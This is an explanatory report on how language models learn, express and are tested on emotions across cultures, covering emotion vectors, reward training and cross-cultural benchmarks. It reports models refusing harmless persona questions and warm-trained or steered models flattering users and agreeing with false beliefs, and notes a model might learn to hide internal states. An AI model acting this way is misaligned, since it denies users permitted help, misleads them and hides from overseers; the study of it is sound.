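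Translation could account for some of these differences. Kwon and colleagues took their 57 emotions from English-language research and had 25 bilingual translators put them into Korean. On average, the translators agreed only about two-thirds of the time, and four more experts made the final choices. Because the list came from English, the study also left out any Korean emotion without an English name. The researchers plan to add such concepts, which could reveal a larger gap. Similarity ratings also show only how a model relates emotion words to one another. Survey-based tests of cultural fit examine more directly how well it judges a person's feelings.

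### Letting writers supply the words

Researchers can rely less on their own list of emotions by collecting the words people use for their feelings. *MASIVE* (2024), a dataset of Reddit posts in English and Spanish, did this by using feeling words it had already found to find more. It collected about 1,600 labels in English and 1,000 in Spanish. Models then had to read a description of an experience and supply the missing feeling word.

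This test treats the writer's own word as the correct answer, so raters don't have to guess a stranger's feelings. But writers don't always choose their words carefully, and automatic collection introduces errors. People who checked the labels found that 88 per cent of the English ones and 72 per cent of the Spanish ones described feelings or similar states. Removing the errors would still leave roughly 1,400 English and 720 Spanish terms, compared with the 27 emotions in Google's Reddit dataset.

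Nicholas Deas, who worked on that dataset, later led a broader study of what models can do with such words. *Characterizing and Evaluating Working Emotion Vocabularies in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Deas, Perez Mejia and colleagues, 2026) tested models on three tasks in English and Spanish: naming the feeling in a text, writing a text that expresses a given feeling, and judging whether a given word refers to a feeling at all. Models that did well on one task did not necessarily do well on another.

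It is risky to judge a chatbot's grasp of emotion from detection tests alone. A model might correctly label a student's message as shame but write about shame in a way that sounds wrong to the student. It might also write convincingly about a feeling whose name it fails to recognise as an emotion word. A developer who wants to know whether a Spanish-speaking user will feel understood has to test what the model writes as well as what it detects.

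### Stable vectors and variable emotions

Sofroniew and colleagues say Claude has "functional emotions", meaning that emotion concepts influence its behaviour in ways modelled on people. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, Goldenberg and Gross (2026) object to the term. The two sides disagree about what a stable vector represents, but neither claims that Claude feels anything.

Goldenberg and Gross see this stability as a reason for doubt. The same event can frighten one person and excite another, depending on how each appraises it, and brain imaging has not found a consistent pattern of activity for each emotion. They therefore think that a consistent fear vector represents the meaning of "fear", not the state of being afraid. They add that fear in people narrows attention, speeds up decisions and lasts for a while, and that the study found no such changes in Claude. Its vectors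 affect the output much as any other feature of the context would.

Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic instead write that models have learned "culturally and linguistically grounded concepts of emotion", and that this resembles the theory of constructed emotion in some respects. The comparison works for the learned concepts but, as they acknowledge, not for the bodily feeling in Barrett's theory, because a language model has no body. So both papers accept that Claude has learned emotion concepts, and they differ mainly on whether the effects of those concepts should be called emotions.

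The contrast between stable vectors and variable human emotion also comes partly from averaging. Averaging 1,200 stories produces a single vector however much the stories differ, so an emotion vector describes the whole group of episodes and not any one of them. To find out whether the model treats individual episodes alike, researchers would have to measure how widely the separate stories scatter around their average. For example, they could test whether shame over an eviction produces nearly the same activations as shame over a failed exam. The vectors also respond to the right emotions in documents quite unlike the stories, so the average must capture something that many episodes share, which gives Goldenberg and Gross some support.

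How clearly emotions separate into groups bears on the older dispute over whether they form distinct families. Hollowell ran an algorithm from 50 random starting points to sort Gemma's 171 vectors into ten groups. About a third of the assignments changed from one run to another. Words for anger mostly stayed together, as did words for fear, but "embarrassed" and "mortified" were among those that moved most. The groups found in Claude included one called "Despair and Shame", whose members were split between guilt and low mood in Gemma.

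Such blurred boundaries fit Russell's view of emotion words better than a division into a few sharply separate families. But the vectors, like the English and Korean ratings, reflect how people use emotion words, so neither they nor the word lists can show whether Ekman's theory or Barrett's is correct.

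## How does training decide which feelings an assistant shows?

A model that has learned how people write about shame, joy and boredom can imitate any of these feelings. Post-training makes it show some of them more often by rewarding replies that express them. Developers can have people compare replies, so that the raters' unwritten preferences determine the reward. They can also define a good emotional outcome in advance and have a program score each conversation against it.

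### How raters' tastes become a reward

Suppose a company shows 100 raters two replies to the student. Reply A says how sorry the assistant is and promises to be there for as long as the student needs. Reply B asks when the parents will hear the result and offers to help work out what to tell them. Eighty raters come from a group that likes open sympathy, and 90 per cent of them choose A. The other 20 come from a group that finds such sympathy embarrassing, and only 20 per cent of them choose A. Reply A therefore gets 72 + 4 = 76 votes. (All these figures are invented.)

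A common type of reward model learns scores whose difference matches the odds that a rater prefers one reply to the other:

score of A − score of B = ln(0.76 ÷ 0.24) = 1.15

Training the model on the larger group alone would have put A ahead by 2.20, while training it on the smaller group alone would have put B ahead by 1.39. The model trained on both groups puts A ahead by 1.15 for everyone who sends this message, although four in five people in the smaller group would rather receive B.

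The next stage of training can widen the gap. In a standard method, the odds of writing A instead of B grow by a factor of e^(1.15 ÷ β), where β controls how closely the assistant must stay to its earlier behaviour. If the assistant used to write the two replies equally often, it will end up writing A 91 per cent of the time when β is 0.5, and 99 per cent of the time when β is 0.25. Users would hardly ever see B, although nearly a quarter of the raters voted for it.

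Even if the company recruited 50 raters from each group, A would still win by 55 votes to 45, because the first group's preference is more lopsided. A reward model can learn to score replies differently for different users if their messages differ visibly, such as in language, and if the company has collected enough comparisons for each kind of user, but it can't distinguish between two people who type the same English sentence.

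Outsiders can't repeat this calculation for a real product because companies have not published the comparisons used to train today's ChatGPT or Claude, or a breakdown of the raters by country, language and age. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, call the exact practices behind commercial models "opaque".

### One training step with a simulated user

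In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese technology company Tencent replaced the raters with a simulated user whose mood is the reward. They used it to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The simulated user is another language model, DeepSeek-V3, playing a character with a personality, a troubling event to talk about and a wish it must not reveal. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), also at Tencent, had developed this simulated user for a chatbot test, described in *Sentient Agent as a Judge*.

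If the character were the student, a training step would go roughly like this. DeepSeek-V3 opens the conversation as the student, with an emotion score of, say, 50 out of 100. Qwen, instructed to act as a friend who is good at making people feel better, replies, "I'm here for you." DeepSeek-V3 then answers a fixed set of questions about what the reply was trying to express, whether it fits the student's hidden wish, what the student is thinking, and how the student feels about the reply. It finishes with a number from −10 to 10. If the student wanted practical advice, it might return −4, which lowers the score to 46, and then write a cooler answer in the student's voice.

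The conversation lasts up to eight turns but ends early if the score reaches 100 or falls very low. The reward is the final score divided by 100, so a conversation that finishes at 62 earns 0.62. The researchers collect 32 conversations, and a training algorithm adjusts Qwen to make the replies in high-scoring conversations more likely. The next step uses new characters.

The prompt defines the score as a mixture of how much the character enjoys the conversation and how engaged the character is in it. From 40 to 70 the character feels neither positive nor negative, and from 10 to 40 the character feels rather negative. At 100 the character thanks the chatbot and says goodbye. The scale therefore measures satisfaction with the chat, and a student could reach 100 without being any readier to face the parents.

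This reward uses no set of emotion labels. An ashamed student and a frightened one can both score 30, and only the text about the character's thoughts distinguishes them. The score is close to a valence scale, but it also reflects engagement.

### Who decided what the simulated user wants

The researchers wrote eight hidden wishes for the characters and spread them fairly evenly over 500 training scenarios. Some characters want to hear that they are not at fault, get sincere praise for something they did, or have someone listen while they pour out their feelings. Others want deep empathy, advice, help with self-reflection, a critical analysis of the problem, or an explanation of why other people behaved as they did.

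These wishes are varied, and half are more about thinking than comfort. But all eight characters want to discuss the matter, and none wants the listener to notice the embarrassment and tactfully change the subject. DeepSeek-V3's instructions also state that the character has come for a heart-to-heart talk, in which "participants usually open up and express their true thoughts and emotions". This is a display rule that would suit many users, but the student's family may follow a different one.

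Language models supplied most of the remaining detail. Given short prompts, a model generates each character's age, job, hobbies and way of speaking, along with rules set in advance for which replies will raise or lower the character's mood. The resulting norms are hard to assign to one culture. The prompt's example character is Li Jiajun, a 28-year-old singing teacher, and the researchers work in China, but their ideas about empathy draw partly on Western counselling research. Wang and colleagues published their prompts and code, so anyone can examine these choices, unlike the private preferences of a company's raters.

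Zhang and colleagues compared the simulated feeling scores with ratings on a questionnaire that counselling researchers use to judge relationships, and found a correlation of .82. This is weaker support than it appears, because DeepSeek-V3 played the character, wrote the character's thoughts and then filled in the questionnaire based on those thoughts. When the researchers used three other models to play the characters, the rankings of the chatbots stayed similar, with correlations of .84 to .94. So the scores don't depend much on one company's model, although models trained on similar text could share assumptions.

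Zhang and colleagues checked the program against four annotators, who read 100 points in conversations and said whether the user's mood should rise or fall. On average, the program agreed with an annotator 85.3 per cent of the time, while the annotators agreed with one another 78.5 per cent of the time. A program can agree with people more often than they agree with one another by giving the most common answer. If three people say "rise" and one says "fall", a program that outputs "rise" agrees with 75 per cent of the people, but only three of the six possible pairs of people, or 50 per cent, agree with each other. Used as a reward, such a program would teach a chatbot to please the typical annotator. Zhang and colleagues say they plan to add more scenarios, including multicultural settings.

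### From 13.3 to 79.2

Before training, Qwen's average final score was 13.3 on 100 test scenarios. The best trained version, which wrote out its reasoning before each reply, scored 79.2. The share of conversations that ended with a fully satisfied character rose from 2 to 42 per cent, and the share that ended with a score below 10 fell from 76 to 9 per cent. Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 82.4 on the same test. Qwen kept most of its other skills, and its score on a set of mathematics problems fell only from 77.8 to 76.6.

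These are large gains, but the test used the same simulated user and the same eight wishes as the training. They show that Qwen learned to satisfy DeepSeek-V3's characters. Wang and colleagues call the reward "verifiable" because the program works out each change in the score in set steps that a person can read. The score still depends entirely on the simulated user's judgement, so it is verifiable in a weaker sense than a mathematics answer, which is right or wrong whatever the marker thinks.

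Training also shifted Qwen's replies from offering solutions toward showing empathy. On the researchers' scale from −5 (offering solutions) to +5 (empathy), Qwen scored −4.50 before training, and the best trained version scored +4.08. That version praised users more often, guessed more at their unspoken feelings, and gave little advice. The student would probably hear more about how the failure feels and less about how to tell the parents.

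One experiment is relevant to users who say less about their feelings. The researchers built a second, "challenging" simulated user that hid its wishes more carefully, expressed less emotion and responded well only to replies that met its particular wish. The table gives the scores of models that wrote out their reasoning.

| Simulated user in training | Score with the ordinary user | Score with the challenging user |
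|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.2 | 59.6 |
| Challenging | 66.4 | 44.7 |

The best model scored nearly 20 points lower with the more reserved characters. Training with reserved characters made performance worse, even in conversations with them. Wang and colleagues suggest that such users give too little feedback for a weak model to learn from. The challenging user was also harder to please, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the drop came from reserve alone. But if real users behave at all similarly, a developer can't assume that adding quieter people to the training will teach an assistant to serve them.

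### What happens when a model becomes warmer

A pleasant reply may be false, and the emotion score includes no separate check for accuracy. In a study published in *Nature* in April 2026, Ibrahim and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested how warmth relates to accuracy by making five models warmer and counting their mistakes. The models, all from 2024, were Llama-8b, Llama-70b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o.

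The researchers took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite each one to be warmer without changing the facts. They then trained the five models on the rewritten replies. Because the models learned from examples instead of a reward, the study shows how warmth affects a model, but not whether raters would have preferred it.

An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), gives the instructions for rewriting. These included showing empathy with the user's situation, using caring language, and offering reassurance and validation of the user's feelings. To create closeness, the rewritten text was also supposed to use the inclusive "we" and an informal style, as if to a trusted friend. People rated the trained models as warmer than the originals, but the instructions describe only one kind of warmth.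 In a language with a formal and an informal word for "you", a writer who followed them would probably choose the informal one, which some users would find disrespectful.

The researchers tested the models on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models got between 4 and 35 per cent of the questions wrong, depending on the test. Warm models made more mistakes on all four tests, with increases ranging from 4.9 percentage points on general knowledge to 8.6 on medicine and averaging 7.43. The article's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, well above these averages, so 7.43 is the better figure for an ordinary question.

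When the researchers added a sentence in which the user expressed sadness, the gap in error rates between the warm models and the originals grew to 11.9 points, 60 per cent larger than usual. Anger and happiness made no clear difference, and the gap shrank to 5.24 points when users expressed admiration for the model. The researchers didn't test whether shame has the same effect as sadness.

Warm models were also about 40 per cent more likely to agree with a user's mistaken belief, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. If the student added, "I think one failed exam means I can't graduate," a warm model might console the student as if this were true.

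Several checks suggest that warmth caused the extra errors. Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on replies rewritten in a cold, direct style, and those models made about as many errors as the originals or fewer. Warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the gap only from 7.43 to 6.99 points. A company that ran only standard tests of knowledge and mathematics would probably miss the problem, because the warm models did about as well on them as before, except for the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on one test.

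It is less clear why warmth has this effect. People often soften the truth to spare someone's feelings, so models may have learned from human writing that warmth and agreement go together. Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest that raters may unintentionally reward warmth over correctness, but no raters chose between replies in their experiment, so it can't test this. They add that developers could train models on examples of people who disagree kindly, such as skilled therapists.

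In the best-known commercial case, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 after widespread reports of excessive flattery, as Sofroniew and colleagues recount. Ibrahim and colleagues cite the episode as a sign that their trade-off already affects products. It shows that a change in personality can get past a large company's tests and reach the public, but not that warmth was to blame, since a model can flatter people without being tender towards them.

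A benchmark based on a user's mood might not catch flattery. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o came first on Zhang and colleagues' test, with a score of 79.9, but that score doesn't measure whether the model flattered people. A character who wants to hear "you did nothing wrong" will score an honest friend and a flatterer by the same standard, which is how their replies affect the character's mood.

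### Flattery and harshness in Claude

In a more direct test, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic strengthened or weakened individual emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5 while it answered users who held doubtful beliefs. Strengthening "happy", "loving" or "calm" made Claude more sycophantic, while weakening them made it less sycophantic but harsher.

In one example, a user believed that their paintings predicted disasters and had become afraid to paint. Claude normally suggested politely that this was coincidence and proposed testing the idea with dated records. When the researchers strengthened the "loving" vector, Claude told the user not to fear the gift and to paint with hope. When they weakened it, Claude rejected the idea more bluntly than usual. When they weakened the "calm" vector instead, Claude swore, said the user was having a mental breakdown and demanded that the user see a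 psychiatrist immediately.

This supports Ibrahim and colleagues' finding with a different method. It also shows that a developer can't stop flattery just by removing affection, and that a quiet manner doesn't prevent it, since "calm" increased sycophancy too. Sofroniew and colleagues would like models to combine honest disagreement with warmth, as a trusted adviser does. No setting in their steering experiment achieved this, because each vector changed both faults at once.

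They also warn against rewarding or punishing displays of emotion directly. If a developer penalised every sign of distress, the model might stop responding properly to situations that deserve concern. It might also learn to hide the state without losing it, and could then start hiding other things.

### Less playful, more brooding

Sofroniew and colleagues compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the base model Anthropic built it from to find out how post-training had affected its emotional manner. They gave both models the same prompts, some neutral and some emotionally charged, and measured the emotion vectors just before each reply began.

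After post-training, vectors such as "brooding", "reflective", "vulnerable", "gloomy" and "sad" were more active. "Playful", "exuberant" and "enthusiastic" were less active, and so were "spiteful" and "obstinate". The assistant had moved towards less pleasant and less activated feelings.

The shift from post-training was similar on neutral and charged prompts, with a correlation of .90 across the vectors, though it was somewhat larger on charged ones. Claude therefore became graver in general, not only when someone is in trouble, and a person with a routine question gets some of the same restraint as the student.

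Much of the emotional pattern came from the base model. When a user wrote about dropping friends and family in favour of the chatbot, "empathetic" and "loving" were highly active both before and after post-training. The base model said it was honoured by the user's trust before gently raising a concern, while the post-trained model said directly that it was concerned. When told it was basically perfect, the base model sounded flattered, but the post-trained model disagreed and said such praise made it a bit uncomfortable.

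Sofroniew and colleagues think training may have pushed Claude away from both gushing enthusiasm and defensive hostility. That fits the examples, but they compared the model only before and after post-training, so they can't say which stage caused the shift. They also can't tell whether anyone at Anthropic wanted a gloomier assistant, since raters who marked down flattery could have produced one by accident.

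The trust games with calm and excited partners suggest that a subdued assistant may suit some people's emotional ideals better than others'. But calm is pleasant, while "brooding" and "gloomy" are unpleasant and closer to the dull states that hardly anyone in Tsai's surveys much wanted. Those surveys asked people what they would like to feel themselves, which may differ from what they want from a chatbot. Sofroniew and colleagues didn't test how users from different cultures respond to Claude's manner, so any match with a particular culture's ideal is a guess.

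### Written rules for a persona

Companies also write down how they want their assistants to behave. OpenAI says in its *Model Spec* (2025) that it trains its models towards the spec's principles, that the public version may leave out some details, and that its products don't yet fully follow the spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the spec the company's formal framework for model behaviour.

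Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which covers its general models but not every specialised one. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company uses the text directly in training, to create examples and to rank replies. A sentence in the constitution can therefore affect the reward. If it favours patience, a patient reply can rank higher even if no rater has compared it with another.

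OpenAI and Anthropic have both asked for warmth in general terms. Ibrahim and colleagues quote an early 2025 version of OpenAI's document, in which the company wanted models to be "empathetic" and "engaging", and a 2024 statement by Anthropic about a "warm relationship" with users. Both companies have since become more specific about some risks. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) report that an update on 18 August 2026 clarified which relational interactions are appropriate for teenagers and how an assistant should handle false premises. The guidance on false premises matters because warm models are more likely to accept them.

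Anthropic has moved away from fixed rules. The technology site The Decoder reports that the company gives "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics" as an example of a rule that can backfire. A student who has failed an exam might need ten minutes' help with a difficult conversation, and could take a referral to a therapist to mean that failing is an illness.

Judgement is more flexible than a rule, but it depends on somebody's idea of kindness. The word "empathetic" doesn't specify whether to name the student's shame. An instruction to respect cultural differences wouldn't settle that either, unless the person or model ranking the replies had information about what this student's family would find kind.

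## How well do chatbots judge and express emotion across cultures?

A chatbot can misread the student's message, for instance by taking shame for sadness, or it can read the message correctly and then express feelings in a way that doesn't suit the people involved. If the student asks for help writing to their parents, a chatbot that has recognised the shame may still draft a long, tearful apology for a family that would prefer two plain sentences. A fair test of either skill needs answers from people in the groups concerned, because a researcher's idea of how Mexicans feel about failure may itself be a stereotype. The researcher has to ask the people and the model the same question, and compare the full spread of answers as well as the averages. Suppose half of a group would hide their shame completely (1 on a scale of 1 to 6) and the other half would show it fully (6). A model that answers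 3 and 4 equally often would match the group's average of 3.5 without describing anybody in it.

### Early tests with Japanese and American norms

Havaldar, Rai and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Language Models are not Multicultural*, first examined embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words and phrases inside a language model. They used software to translate 271 English emotion words into Spanish, Chinese and Japanese. For each language, they measured how far each emotion was from the others, then checked how well these distances matched the English ones. When each language had its own model, the average correlation with English was only .06 for Japanese, .21 for Chinese and .22 for Spanish. In a single model trained on many languages, it was .49 for Japanese, .44 for Chinese and .63 for Spanish.

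English changed the least in the shared model. Its emotion embedding distances correlated at .76 with those in the English-only model, while the other three languages correlated at .32 to .38 with their own single-language models. Havaldar and colleagues therefore called the shared model's emotion embeddings Anglocentric. The single-language models were trained on different collections of text, which probably explains part of the gap.

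The team also put 19 questions to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, such as how it would feel if guests kept their shoes on in the house. Two volunteers for each language rated how closely the answers matched what they would expect from a native speaker. The English answers scored best. For China and Japan, answers to questions in the local language scored lower than answers to English questions that began "You live in China" or "You live in Japan". In one English answer for Japan, GPT-4 said it would feel nervous about confronting a friend at the friend's home. In Japanese, it called the idea fun and exciting. But the Japanese question used *taiketsu*, a word for a showdown that can also describe a game or match, so the translation may have caused the odd reply.

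Dudy, Ahmad and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Cultural Representations of Emotions in LLMs through Mixed Emotion Survey*, compared five models with a 2010 study of people. In that study, Japanese participants reported more mixed feelings about their own successes than Americans did. Dudy and colleagues ran a similar survey 80 times each in Japanese and English, then checked seven differences between the answers in the two languages. A model gained a point for each difference that went in the same direction as in the human study and lost a point for each that went in the opposite direction. GPT-3.5 scored 2 out of 7, and the other four models, including GPT-4, scored 0. The language of the survey affected the answers more than an instruction to answer as a Japanese or American participant did.

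Neither study was a strong test. Eight volunteers are too few to represent speakers of four languages. Dudy and colleagues had ChatGPT write new situations, so the models and the people weren't answering the same questions. Two of the seven differences found in people had also missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The models are long out of date.

### Which feelings would an American show?

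*Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) made a much closer comparison. Its human data came from *Emotionally expressive interdependence in Latin America* (2024), whose lead author, Cristina Salvador, also worked on the study of models. The 598 participants were 198 European Americans, 197 Mexicans and 203 Chileans. They imagined doing well or badly in an exam, and hearing good or bad news about friends or family. For each situation, they rated from 1 to 6 how strongly they would express 12 emotions, through gestures or facial expressions, while discussing it with friends and family.

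Four of the emotions were engaging (closeness to others, friendly feelings, guilt and shame) and four were disengaging (self-esteem, pride, anger and frustration). The other four were calmness, happiness, unhappiness and elation.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues put the same questions to six models: DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Phi 4, Mistral 7B, Qwen 3 32B and a small GPT model from OpenAI. They told each model to answer as a white American, a Mexican or a Chilean, and used Spanish for the Mexican and the Chilean, as the human study had. They asked each question 190 times, for 164,160 answers in all.

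In the human study, Latin Americans expressed engaging emotions more strongly than disengaging ones, and European Americans did the reverse. All six models portrayed both groups as expressing engaging emotions more strongly than disengaging ones. Five also portrayed European Americans as expressing engaging emotions more strongly than Latin Americans did, the opposite of what people reported.

One of the paper's tables lists anger as engaging and guilt as disengaging, which would undermine the result if the researchers had analysed the data that way. This is probably an error in the table, because the paper's text and appendix classify both emotions correctly, and the human study counts guilt as engaging. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also reproduced the original human findings with their own analysis. The error affects only negative emotions, and the models exaggerated positive engaging emotions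 the most.

The researchers gave a model +1 for each human finding it reproduced, −1 for each it reversed, and 0 for each where it showed no clear difference. They report totals of 1 to 4 out of a possible 9, but they list only eight findings, and the scores for Phi and Qwen add up to less than their reported totals. The table below shows the sum of the eight scores for each model.

| Model | Latin American prompts in Spanish | Latin American prompts in English |
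|---|---|---|
| GPT | 3 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 2 | 4 |
| Phi 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 2 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 3 | 4 |

Even these scores may overstate how well the models capture cultural differences. A program that ignored nationality and always rated friendly, cheerful feelings highest would correctly show Latin Americans favouring engaging emotions, and everyone expressing friendliness more than pride and positive emotions more than negative ones. It would get the European Americans' preference for disengaging emotions wrong. If it also rated anger and frustration above guilt and shame, as five of the six models did, it would score 3. No model scored higher when the Latin American prompts were in Spanish.

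### More than a Western default

The early results for Chinese and Japanese fit a common explanation for cultural errors, that models learn mostly from English text and so attribute Western feelings to everyone. Bhattacharyya and colleagues' results fit it less well. A model with a Western default should describe Americans accurately and make Mexicans and Chileans too much like them, but the models in their study portrayed Americans as too warm.

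Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest that post-training could have this effect by rewarding pleasant replies, and the models' particular emphasis on friendliness and closeness fits that idea. They also suggest that models confuse the feelings Americans approve of with the feelings Americans show. Running the survey on models without post-training would help decide between these explanations, but the team didn't do so.

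In unpleasant situations, both groups of people expressed anger and frustration more strongly than guilt and shame. For a bad exam result, the models rated guilt and shame about as high as anger and frustration, or higher. A chatbot writing for an American or Mexican student who has failed an exam might therefore make the message more ashamed and less annoyed than the student would. But the survey asked about gestures and facial expressions, and people may show different feelings in writing.

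Developers couldn't fix such errors with a single setting for cultures that emphasise relationships. Salvador's team also surveyed people in Japan, who expressed positive emotions less, and guilt and shame more, than European Americans or Latin Americans did. A chatbot that suited users in Mexico could therefore seem effusive to users in Japan.

### A narrow range of answers

To measure how varied the answers were, Bhattacharyya and colleagues calculated an effective number of categories:

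N = exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*)

Here *p* is the share of answers at each point on the scale. If the answers are spread evenly over the six points, N is 6. If 90 per cent of the answers are 5 and 10 per cent are 6, N is only about 1.4. For human answers, N averaged 4.9 for the United States and 5.3 for both Mexico and Chile. For the models' answers, it averaged 2.8 for the United States, 3.3 for Mexico and 3.2 for Chile.

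The researchers then raised the temperature, which makes a model choose less likely words more often. This hardly changed how varied most models' answers were. Qwen's answers as an American became far more varied, but its overall match with the human findings got worse. The models also resembled one another more than they resembled people. The average correlation was .72 between two models and .47 between a model and the human participants, so a second company's chatbot may be a poor check on the first.

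Some narrowness in the model's answers is natural in this kind of test, because the 198 Americans differed in age, temperament and family life, while the model received the same short description of an American 190 times. More varied descriptions might have produced more varied answers.

A chatbot often has little information about a new user and may treat them as typical. When the American character had done badly in an exam, the models gave every positive emotion the same rating every time. People in that situation expressed engaging positive emotions, such as closeness to others, more strongly than disengaging ones, such as pride. A student who has failed may feel closer to the friend they tell, and a chatbot that predicts only unpleasant feelings could miss this.

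### Four hundred questions in six countries

*CULEMO* (Belay, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) covered more countries with a simpler task. The researchers wrote 400 questions about how someone would feel in everyday situations, such as not tipping a waiter or learning that their parents had arranged their marriage without asking them. At least five people in each of six countries answered by choosing joy, fear, sadness, anger, guilt or neutral, and the majority's choice became the correct answer. The researchers told them to count shame as guilt, so this test can't show whether a model would recognise the student's shame as shame.

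The correct answers for Germany and India were the same on only 29 per cent of the questions, and no two countries had the same correct answers on more than 55 per cent. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two of the 11 models when the prompt named the country.

| Country and local language | GPT-4, in English | GPT-4, in the local language | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in English | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in the local language |
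|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (English) | 60 | – | 57 | – |
| Mexico (Spanish) | 64 | 65 | 58 | 61 |
| United Arab Emirates (Arabic) | 55 | 48 | 48 | 54 |
| Ethiopia (Amharic) | 54 | 29 | 51 | 49 |
| Germany (German) | 51 | 50 | 46 | 42 |
| India (Hindi) | 40 | 40 | 40 | 36 |

These figures aren't comparable across countries, so they don't establish that models understand Mexicans best and Indians worst. For Germany, "neutral" was the correct answer to 87 per cent of the questions, so a program that always answered "neutral" would have scored 87. The best of the 11 models scored 72. The same program would have scored 58 for the Emirates, again better than GPT-4, and 50.5 for the United States. The results therefore depend heavily on how often a model answers "neutral".

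The majority of German raters chose "neutral" even for the news of getting into medical school. It is hard to believe that most Germans would feel nothing, and some raters may have taken "neutral" to mean that the situation was ordinary.

Discarding minority answers also hides disagreement within a country, as in Google's Reddit dataset. Belay and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using the individual answers.

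GPT-4 often failed to adapt when the prompt named a different country. In one published example, it predicted anger about the arranged marriage for all six countries, while the majority in Germany, Ethiopia, India and Mexico chose "neutral". With no country in the prompt, its English answers matched the Mexican labels best, at 63 per cent, followed by the American labels at 58 per cent. They matched only 46 per cent of the German labels, a lower share than for the Emirati or Ethiopian labels, so again the pattern doesn't look like a simple Western default.

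Models did better when Belay and colleagues reduced the choices to positive, negative and neutral. GPT-4's score for India, with questions in Hindi, rose from 40 to 62 per cent. Some improvement is inevitable with fewer choices, but the rise also means that many of GPT-4's errors confused one unpleasant feeling with another.

### English or the user's own language?

English prompts brought all six models closer to the human results in the comparison of European and Latin Americans. Bhattacharyya and colleagues conclude that the models hold more knowledge about Latin Americans in English than in Spanish. The improvement could also come from the models using the rating scale differently in each language. In the original test, the models answered in English as Americans and in Spanish as Mexicans and Chileans. If a model tends to give higher numbers in English, Americans will look more expressive,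 and using English for everyone removes the problem. The detailed scores fit this explanation, because the only findings that changed were those that compare the groups, such as which is more expressive, and not those that only compare kinds of emotion.

In Belay and colleagues' results for Mexico, GPT-4 did almost equally well in Spanish and English, and Claude did slightly better in Spanish. The clearest loss was in Amharic, where GPT-4's score fell from 54 to 29 per cent, probably because it had seen little Amharic. The same problem lowered the scores for Emakhuwa in the BRIGHTER tests. Kwon and colleagues compared English and Korean emotion concepts and found a small gain from asking in Korean. These results don't support a general rule that either English or local-language prompts fit a culture better.

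Naming the user's country seems to help only a little. Belay and colleagues write that it raised GPT-4's score in Hindi by 21 points, but their tables show 41 per cent without the country and 40 per cent with it. In English, naming the country raised GPT-4's scores by 0 to 6 points.

### Reading what people wrote

Turdubaeva and Lee (2026), in *Dual Perspectives in Emotion Attribution*, tested more directly whether models misread people. They took 350 events from each of 15 countries from Scherer and Wallbott's collection of emotional events, and treated the emotion the writer reported as the correct answer. Each country had 50 events for each of the seven emotions, so always giving the same answer would score 14 per cent. They asked six models to label every event 15 times, answering as a person from a different country each time.

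GPT-4o's accuracy depended far more on the writer's country than on the nationality it imitated. It averaged 62 per cent on reports from China and 80 per cent on those from Austria and Malawi, but its average varied only from 72 to 75 per cent across the nationalities it imitated. Imitating a Chinese person raised its accuracy on the Chinese reports to 67 per cent. Across all 15 countries, however, its accuracy was 74.1 per cent when the nationalities matched and 73.9 per cent overall.

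The differences between countries don't follow a Western/non-Western divide. GPT-4o did better on reports from Honduras (79 per cent) and India (78) than on those from New Zealand (71) and Sweden (69). Some countries' reports may be clearer, or may have kept more detail in translation, since the models read all of them in English. Turdubaeva and Lee didn't ask people to label the same events, so it's unclear whether China scored low because the models misread Chinese writers or because the translated reports would puzzle anyone.

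The errors followed a more consistent pattern by emotion. Every model recognised joy well, with F1 scores above .93. For shame and guilt, F1 rarely passed .65, because the models confused the two and often labelled shame as sadness. Adding shame to the list of labels lets a model recognise the student's feeling, but the model may still label it as sadness.

### When a nationality becomes a stereotype

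Persona prompting means telling a model to answer as a member of some group. It lets researchers change the group and keep everything else the same. But the answers show what the model associates with the group, which may be little more than a stereotype.

*From Anger to Joy* (Kamruzzaman, Al Monsur and colleagues, 2025) used the method with 110 nationalities and four models, including GPT-4o-mini. Every persona received the same 7,665 events from Scherer and Wallbott's collection. The models assigned shame more often to personas from Asia and the Pacific, fear and joy to those from Africa, and embarrassment to those from Western Europe and similar countries. When asked to explain its answers about an argument with a spouse over a new house, Llama 3.2 assigned shame to the Chinese persona, citing Confucian family values, and anxiety about the relationship to the American persona.

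Llama also refused to answer more often for people from Asia and the Pacific (6.0 per cent) than for people from elsewhere (3.3 to 3.8 per cent). For example, it refused to name a feeling that a North Korean might have about getting on a crowded bus.

Kamruzzaman and colleagues then compared the models' answers with the emotions people had reported. The figures below are the average percentages of correct answers.

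| Writer's country | Shame | Guilt |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 20 | 79 |
| Australia | 20 | 87 |
| China | 34 | 47 |
| India | 50 | 61 |
| Malawi | 65 | 78 |

The models recognised most of the guilt that Americans and Australians reported but missed four-fifths of the shame. Although they assigned more shame to Asian personas, they still missed about two-thirds of the shame in Chinese reports.

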